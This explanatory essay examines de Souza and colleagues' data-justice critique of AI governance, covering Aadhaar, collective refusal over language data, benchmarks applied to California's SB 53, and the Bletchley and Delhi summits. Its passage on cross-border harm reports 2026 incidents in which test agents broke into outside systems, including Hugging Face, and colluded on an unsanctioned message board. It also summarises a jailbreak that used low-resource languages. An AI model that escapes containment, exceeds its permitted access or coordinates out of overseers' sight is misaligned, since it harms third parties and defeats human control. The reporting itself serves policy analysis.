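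Participation is the obvious standard by which a pluralist can condemn a local system, and Aadhaar does badly on it. Indians built Aadhaar and the services that run on top of it, but the Indian public took little part. A volunteer-staffed non-profit called iSPIRT created those services, known as India Stack, which handle payments, signatures and documents. Privacy International, a campaign group that Mishra quotes, objected that this put an important public system beyond the reach of India's laws on freedom of information and procurement.

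But participation can't be the only standard. In a village of 200 families on rations, a fingerprint machine might serve 190 of them faster than the old ledger and stop the shopkeeper from cheating, but reject the other ten because manual work has worn their fingerprints smooth. A democratic vote would keep the machine. Calling this an injustice to the ten families requires a minimum that no vote can remove, such as a rule that nobody loses their food because a scan failed.

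De Souza already has a minimum of this kind in the Tilburg project's freedom to refuse a technology, which de Souza and Martin call "non-use". That standard applies equally to Indian and American systems. The 2024 paper condemns exploitation and dehumanisation wherever they occur, but does not explain why they should count as wrongs in every one of its many worlds. It could openly endorse a universal minimum, with plural rules beyond it. But somebody would have to write that minimum, and it would look much like human rights, whose focus on individuals several contributors to the special issue distrust.

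### A norm from civil society

De Souza and Taylor's "Rebooting the global consensus", published in *Big Data & Society* in April 2025, is about how people without a state behind them might set such standards. In international politics, a norm is a shared expectation of proper conduct, and governments often rely on norms where no court can compel them. The people who first promote a norm, whom political scientists call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few governments. Others follow as staying out becomes embarrassing, and eventually most stop questioning the norm. The ban on landmines developed this way. A handful of organisations launched a campaign in 1992, sympathetic governments took it up, and more than a hundred governments signed a treaty in 1997.

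De Souza and Taylor argue that civil society organisations around the world are now building a norm, "nothing about us without us", against the international consensus that data is a commodity. The slogan is best known from the disability rights movement. The 2006 United Nations convention on disability obliges governments to consult disabled people closely, through the organisations that represent them, on decisions that concern them. De Souza and Taylor's version goes well beyond consultation, giving the people a dataset represents the right to permit or refuse its use. They exercise this right together, through "structures of democratic representation", rather than by each clicking a box.

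The paper grounds this right in data's connections to bodies, land, community and labour. Its subtitle includes the phrase "inalienability of digital bodies", and the holder of something inalienable can't sell it off completely. On this view, a company that has bought a recording of someone's voice would still owe the speaker something.

Indigenous peoples have developed the idea furthest through Indigenous data sovereignty, their claim to govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. Ausloos and de Souza (2025) explain in *The Many Faces of Data Access* that its advocates see data as living and as central to a person's autonomy. Māori writers whom Mishra cites call data a *taonga*, a treasure with guardians but no single owner. India's 2019 draft policy also cited a Māori data network as an example of taking back control. However, the Indian government was using the Māori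 idea to support the state and domestic business, while the idea itself concerns a people's authority over its own data, often against the state.

De Souza and Taylor consider this civil society work comparable in scale and scope to norm-making by states, and say that scholars who exclude activists from the ranks of norm-makers overlook a source of power. The complaint about exclusion is somewhat overstated, since scholars have long studied activists as norm entrepreneurs, often using the landmine campaigners as a case. The suggestion that civil society's norms deserve to be taken as seriously in their own right as those of states is newer, but harder to accept, because thousands of organisations may agree on a principle while the companies that hold the data ignore it.

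A norm can have some force without enforcement. Staff, customers and funders may punish a company that flouts it, and a government may later turn it into law. But the landmine ban had a treaty, and the United States, Russia and China still never joined it, while Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave in 2025 once they felt threatened. No treaty applies "Nothing about us without us" to data, and the AI companies have a strong financial reason to resist the principle. Public broadcasters, universities and aid donors will probably be the first to follow it, because they depend more on public trust. They also hold many of the recordings and records that the companies would like to have.

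### Who may refuse on behalf of a language

A community radio station might have recorded 300 of the 50,000 speakers of a language, and a company might offer to pay for the archive to train a model to recognise speech in that language. If the company asks each person separately, perhaps 240 agree and 60 refuse, and it trains on the 240. The 60 have kept their own voices out, but their refusals have achieved very little, because the finished model also works on their speech and a call centre or a police force can use it on them.

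This is the best argument for a collective right. If the community decides first and says no, the company gets nothing. But some of the 240 wanted the money, or a phone that can recognize their grandmother's speech, and they would lose that. A collective right to refuse also gives the community power over members who would have said yes, so de Souza and Taylor's norm needs an account of when a majority, or a committee, may use that power.

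It also needs someone to speak for the 50,000. The station manager has the tapes. The elders have authority, but they may be the same elders who would not hear the widow's claim to her land. The district council is elected, but partly by people who speak other languages, and it doesn't answer to speakers who have moved to the city. Requiring democratic representation rules out a private deal with the manager and probably a decision by the elders alone, but leaves open which of the remaining bodies to choose. Ausloos and de Souza warn that researchers with access to data tend to become its interpreters and gatekeepers, and a language board could do the same. Elections by the speakers, short terms and published contracts would help if someone funded them.

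Even a good board may control less than it seems to. Wijne (2026), in *Governing Data, Governing Power*, applied a framework for participation to data projects in the Global South and found that a community's influence varied across parts of a single project's governance. The board might decide who records whom but have no say in what the company does with the model afterwards. That is a serious weakness because removing recordings from a trained model usually means training it again, so the useful time to refuse is before the company has the files.

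A community that refuses to share its recordings may also be choosing to stay badly served. The Republic (2026) reports that 12 large language models, tested on 15 tasks in 64 African languages, did worse than in widely used languages. De Souza and colleagues themselves cite with approval 48 African language researchers who want such systems to include neglected languages. Including these languages is compatible with a power to refuse if that power is mainly a way to bargain. The board could agree on condition that the company pays, lets local developers use the model free of charge and keeps it away from the police. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, went further by keeping control of recordings that speakers had given it and training its own speech recognition.

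A company that dislikes the terms may get its data elsewhere. It can copy radio broadcasts from the internet or, if the language is spoken across a border, record people in a neighbouring country that has no board. Kiswahili has more than 140 million speakers in several countries, and no body could plausibly refuse on behalf of them all. This is a drawback of pluralism, because companies can more easily pick the weakest regime when there are more of them. De Souza and colleagues address the problem only in outline. They want rules for every stage from collecting data to selling products, and a global responsibility on powerful states and companies.

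One way to enforce this would be to check for permission where companies sell the finished product. The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty on genetic resources such as medicinal plants, offers a precedent. Countries that join must take steps to ensure that researchers and companies on their territory obtained such material with the consent of the country it came from, where that country requires it. For speech data, the European Union is the market most likely to impose a similar condition, so the norm would spread through the Brussels Effect, which de Souza and his co-authors criticise. They could probably accept that, since the European rule would only require companies to ask for permission, and the speakers would still decide whether to give it.

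## How the critique bears on AI ethics and AI safety

De Souza addresses AI most directly in a 2025 article with Taylor, Martin and López Solano. Their thesis, which is also the title, is that governing artificial intelligence means governing data. AI systems learn from data, so Taylor and colleagues judge any scheme for governing AI by whether it redistributes power.

The same four researchers gave a good example in their 2022 study for the European Parliament. Dutch officials flagged families for childcare-benefit fraud based on attributes such as dual nationality, and reports treated the affair as a failure of AI. Lopez Solano and colleagues think the main problem was the officials' decision to treat nationality as a sign of fraud, rather than the automation. Clerks with paper files could have done the same thing more slowly. A rule about which data the state may use against people would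 have helped these families more than a rule about algorithms.

The thesis works well for systems that sort people but less well for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. An agent can do harm that has little to do with whose data it learned from.

### Who controls the data

Most existing data rules rest on one or more of three ideas. The market-based approach treats data as an asset that firms may trade unless a law says otherwise. The United States comes close to this approach. The draft World Trade Organization rules on digital trade that Lopez Solano and colleagues examined did too. Those rules let states restrict data flows for privacy or security but named no other right as a reason.

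Many laws limit the data market by protecting personal data, which is about identifiable people, while letting non-personal data circulate. But data that identifies no one can still get people killed. In South Sudan, militias hacked satellite images that showed settlements but no individuals, and learned from them which communities they had not yet attacked.

Strategic sovereignty treats data as a national asset, as India's 2019 draft policy did. It is also the idea behind Russia's requirement that companies process Russian citizens' data on servers in the country.

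Taylor and colleagues then examine six models for putting such ideas into practice. Suppose a company wants to train a diagnostic system on chest X-rays held by a city's hospitals. Under a public data trust, a public body would decide on everyone's behalf and could require that the public benefit. In a data collaborative, the hospitals and the company would pool their data, and an independent third party would manage it. A data commons would make the scans a shared resource with rules about who may use them. In a data cooperative, the patients would govern the collection together. Under personal data sovereignty, each patient would decide whether to share their own scans, perhaps in return for payment. Indigenous data sovereignty would give an Indigenous people control over its members' scans.

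Most of these models were still pilots in 2022, and Lopez Solano and colleagues concluded that none of them works as a stand-alone solution. A trust can serve the patients, or it can give a technology company control of hospital records under a reassuring name. They write that large technology firms had already used trusts in this second way in some regions. The four benchmarks are meant to tell a good arrangement from a bad one. The 2022 study puts them as questions:

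- **Public infrastructure and goods:** do the benefits go mainly to the public, and do public services stay intact?
- **Inclusiveness:** do the rights cover everyone affected, including migrants and people abroad, and allow for the fact that some people find it harder to claim them?
- **Contestability and accountability:** can people object, refuse and get redress?
- **Global responsibility:** do the rule-makers consider what their rules will do in other countries?

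In 2012 South Africa handed the distribution of welfare payments to a technology firm, whose subsidiaries used that position to push deceptive offers at recipients. Many recipients ended up destitute, and the state struggled to fix the problem because it had come to depend on the firm. The arrangement failed on public goods and accountability, and a privacy notice would not have prevented that.

The benchmarks are more useful for exposing a bad arrangement than for choosing between two decent ones. For example, they provide no way to decide whether the X-ray trust should reserve its scans for local hospitals or share them with clinics in poorer countries. Reserving them would protect a public good, while sharing them would do better on global responsibility but might cause the trust to lose control of the scans.

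Two published commentaries accept the benchmarks and raise the question of where the power to apply them would come from. Hintz (2025), in *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance*, wants citizens involved at every level, from single AI systems to the norms behind policy. Research at Hintz's Data Justice Lab in Cardiff found that ordinary people on British citizen juries could discuss AI in enough depth to make recommendations, some of which influenced policy. But the juries seldom had any power to decide, and the organisers had considerable room to steer them, for instance towards accepting a use of data.

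In *What role can governance play in data justice?*, Dencik (2025) is more worried about timing. Powerful interests now openly call for AI without restraint and have pushed governance aside, so Dencik thinks the benchmarks will mean little unless they connect to political mobilisation. This objection is harder to answer, because citizen juries and benchmarks depend on a government that is willing to listen to the juries and reject projects that fail the benchmarks.

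The September 2025 reply, *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*, asks whether data governance still matters amid what it calls the "AI wars", and considers the case for challenging how data governance has been captured and the limits it now has. The "also" in the title is a concession to the commentators that control over data is one source of power among several. A company with enough chips, money and political allies may be able to tolerate strict data rules.

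### Fairness, transparency and the power to refuse

Much of AI ethics consists of principles, such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy, which companies adopted eagerly in the 2010s. Lopez Solano and colleagues see this adoption partly as a way of avoiding law, and they cite people inside the field in support. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist, argued in 2019 that AI developers lack what makes medical ethics work, including common aims, duties to the people they serve and proven ways to turn principles into practice. Luciano Floridi, a leading advocate of data ethics, wrote in 2021 that self-regulation had not worked.

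Suppose an employer uses software marketed as able to read a job applicant's personality from her face. The vendor can make it equally accurate or inaccurate for every ethnic group, and the employer can tell every applicant about it. The software then does well on fairness and transparency. But an applicant who objects loses her chance of the job, so her consent means very little. Lopez Solano and colleagues used this kind of case to criticize the draft of the EU's AI Act, which relied mainly on informing people. The final Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

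The critique adds attention to whether people can say no to a system, who profits from it, and who decided to build it. Hintz quotes the 2025 article on this point: "Contestability is a question of power, not design." A designer can add an appeal button to a welfare system, but a claimant also needs an official who must read the appeal and can restore the payment.

The critique and AI ethics have plenty of common ground. Accountability and inclusion appear on most lists of ethical principles, and Lopez Solano and colleagues say they do not discount principles such as UNESCO's. Technical work in AI ethics can also provide measurements that the benchmarks can't. For example, a fairness audit can establish that a fingerprint scanner rejects manual labourers five times as often as office workers. Without that figure, the labourers would find it much harder to prove their complaint.

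### What the 2024 paper says about Bletchley

De Souza and colleagues say little about AI safety, the work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. In a passage about American and British efforts to lead AI regulation, they report in one sentence that Britain held a two-day AI safety summit in November 2023, that the AI Safety Institute was launched there, and that 28 countries signed a declaration promising to keep meeting about AI risks. In the next paragraph, they say that the Brussels Effect, or a potential "Washington or Bletchley Park effect", exports Euro-American ideologies, standards and values that often promote exploitation. Their example is the GDPR, and they name no safety rule in the passage that has spread in this way.

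These sentences are about who sets standards. Anyone who cites de Souza to claim that catastrophic risk is imaginary or that safety research does harm is going well beyond the text.

So far the Bletchley Park effect has been weak. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the declaration alongside richer states, but safety institutes have spread mostly among rich countries. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* reports that Japan, South Korea and Canada committed to safety institutes around the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, and that the ten countries which agreed to cooperate on safety science were largely from the Global North. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, has since described his country as the only Global South member of the international group of institutes, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching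 the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). The complaint that most of the world can't join them is nearly the reverse of the one de Souza and his co-authors make about data protection, where they object that Europe imposes its rules.

### A Californian law against the four benchmarks

The benchmarks were written with data in mind, but they can also be tried on a law about frontier AI, the most capable models. This exercise and its results are this reference's own, not de Souza's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, protects certain whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state.

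The law sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers could use, but building the cluster depends on later funding. Otherwise, the law leaves the machines and models with the companies.

The law is inclusive in some ways but not others. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It doesn't require the victims to be Californian, so 51 deaths in Mombasa count as much as 51 in Oakland. But it takes far more destruction to reach the property threshold in a poor district of Kenya than in San Francisco. The definition also excludes slow harm, such as a thousand data labellers developing trauma over three years, because there is no single incident to report.

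SB 53 does best on accountability. The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own published frameworks, and members of the public can report incidents. But only California's attorney general can sue for those fines, and the whistleblower rules protect employees who work on safety risks, so they leave out a labeller at an outsourcing firm in Nairobi.

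Global responsibility is harder to judge. A regulator in Accra can read the published frameworks for free and learn things that Ghana could never have forced a company to disclose. But each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and people outside California had no vote on the law. Taylor and colleagues would probably see this as self-regulation, even though it is backed by a fine.

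### Harm that crosses borders

Someone who works on AI safety could fairly say that this exercise measures the law against the wrong danger. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a pathogen, the disease would reach people who had never used the model and would probably do the most damage where hospitals were weakest. In the Covid pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine. A family in rural Malawi therefore has a strong interest in the tests a company in San Francisco runs before releasing a model.

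Contestability usually provides redress after someone has been harmed and complains. That suits a wrongly refused loan, but it can't remedy a harm so large that it leaves no one to complain or nothing to restore. Such harms have to be prevented.

Events in 2026 make the case more concrete. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a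 misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

None of this was a catastrophe, but data rules would have done little to prevent it. The agents could still have got out even if a cooperative had owned every sentence they learned from and paid every author. Data governance can reduce some dangers, for instance by keeping texts on pathogens out of the training data, but containing an agent takes other measures, such as isolated machines, monitoring and someone with the authority to stop the test. SB 53 might not cover the Hugging Face break-in either, since most of its categories of reportable incident require death or injury.

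This is the clearest limit on the claim that governing AI means governing data, but it is less damaging to the broader critique. If people should have a say in what affects them, then people in the Global South have a claim against companies that expose them to catastrophic risk without asking them. That argument follows from de Souza's principles, though it doesn't appear in the Bletchley passage.

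Some researchers in the Global South already work on these dangers. The ILINA Program in Nairobi, for example, supports African researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI. But Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, objects that global safety discussions focus on frontier risks and ignore immediate harms such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy sorts risks into four kinds: environmental, system-level (such as bias), structural (such as unemployment), and risks to African values. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, present these categories as a deliberate departure from Europe's. The strategy has no separate category for catastrophic risks, so a safety researcher might well find the list incomplete, but it shows which risks African governments chose to prioritize.

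The two agendas compete for money, staff and time at summits, but their disagreement about openness goes deeper. A laboratory in Nairobi that downloads an open model can adapt it to Kiswahili without a foreign company's permission, and no company can later switch it off. For the same reason, nobody can recall the model if it turns out to help people make weapons. People who want to spread power over AI will tend to favour releasing models, while those who fear catastrophe will often want the most dangerous ones kept in few hands. A sensible compromise would restrict only models that fail specific danger tests, but at present it is mostly companies and a few rich governments that set those tests.

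Pluralism is also awkward here because companies can operate where the rules are weakest. They can already do this with speech data, and it would be far more serious with dangerous agents. The limit on those agents probably has to be the same everywhere, which makes it more important that many countries help write it.

In other places the agendas support each other. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. The model is old now, but neglecting a language is still unfair to its speakers and can still leave a gap that anyone with translation software can use. Both sides also have reason to want independent inspection and penalties. Lopez Solano and colleagues contrast the precautionary principle with the usual risk-based approach, which lets a system's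 developers judge its dangers. Many people in AI safety would also distrust developers to make that judgment.

### Whether Delhi changed who sets the agenda

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). If power moves to where the meeting is held, that shift should have been visible in New Delhi.

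Bletchley concentrated on the dangers of frontier models. Delhi organised its programme around people, planet and progress, and its declaration promoted wider access to AI, open-source systems and economic growth. India's turn as sole host can't explain all of this change, because the Paris summit of 2025, which India co-hosted, had already moved away from safety towards innovation and economic opportunity.

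More countries also took part. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed the declaration but agreed to nothing binding, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Research ICT Africa called the governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin" and regretted that no new coalition of middle powers came out of the meeting, although investors had pledged more than $200 billion.

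Access to the people in charge changed least. Kushang Mishra's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* (2026) reports criticism that civil society had no equivalent to the closed government tracks and the invitation-only sessions for chief executives. The head of the American delegation rejected the idea of global AI governance. After years of talk about data sovereignty, India concentrated on attracting investment from large technology firms. A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute had warned that India risked becoming a place where foreign companies adapt and scale their models, with little control over them. At Delhi, Thigo said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". On that view, most of Europe is also outside the global north of AI, and moving a summit from Paris to Delhi was unlikely to make much difference.

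Still, the hosts got two voluntary commitments from leading AI developers, according to IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*. The developers agreed to share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, and to strengthen testing across languages and contexts. The Indian government had an obvious reason to ask for the second, since the country has 22 official languages. That commitment changed the agenda, even though the companies can drop it without penalty.

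A group of research organisations also launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit. It plans multilingual tests, a classification of gender-related harms, and evaluations of AI tools for health workers. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained why translation alone is not enough. In some local languages, the expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", and a chatbot that misunderstands it may fail to recognise an emergency.

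The network has no authority over the companies, but it also plans guidelines for public procurement, which may be its most useful work. A health ministry that refuses to buy a chatbot until it recognises that phrase has more influence over the developer than the Delhi declaration gives it.
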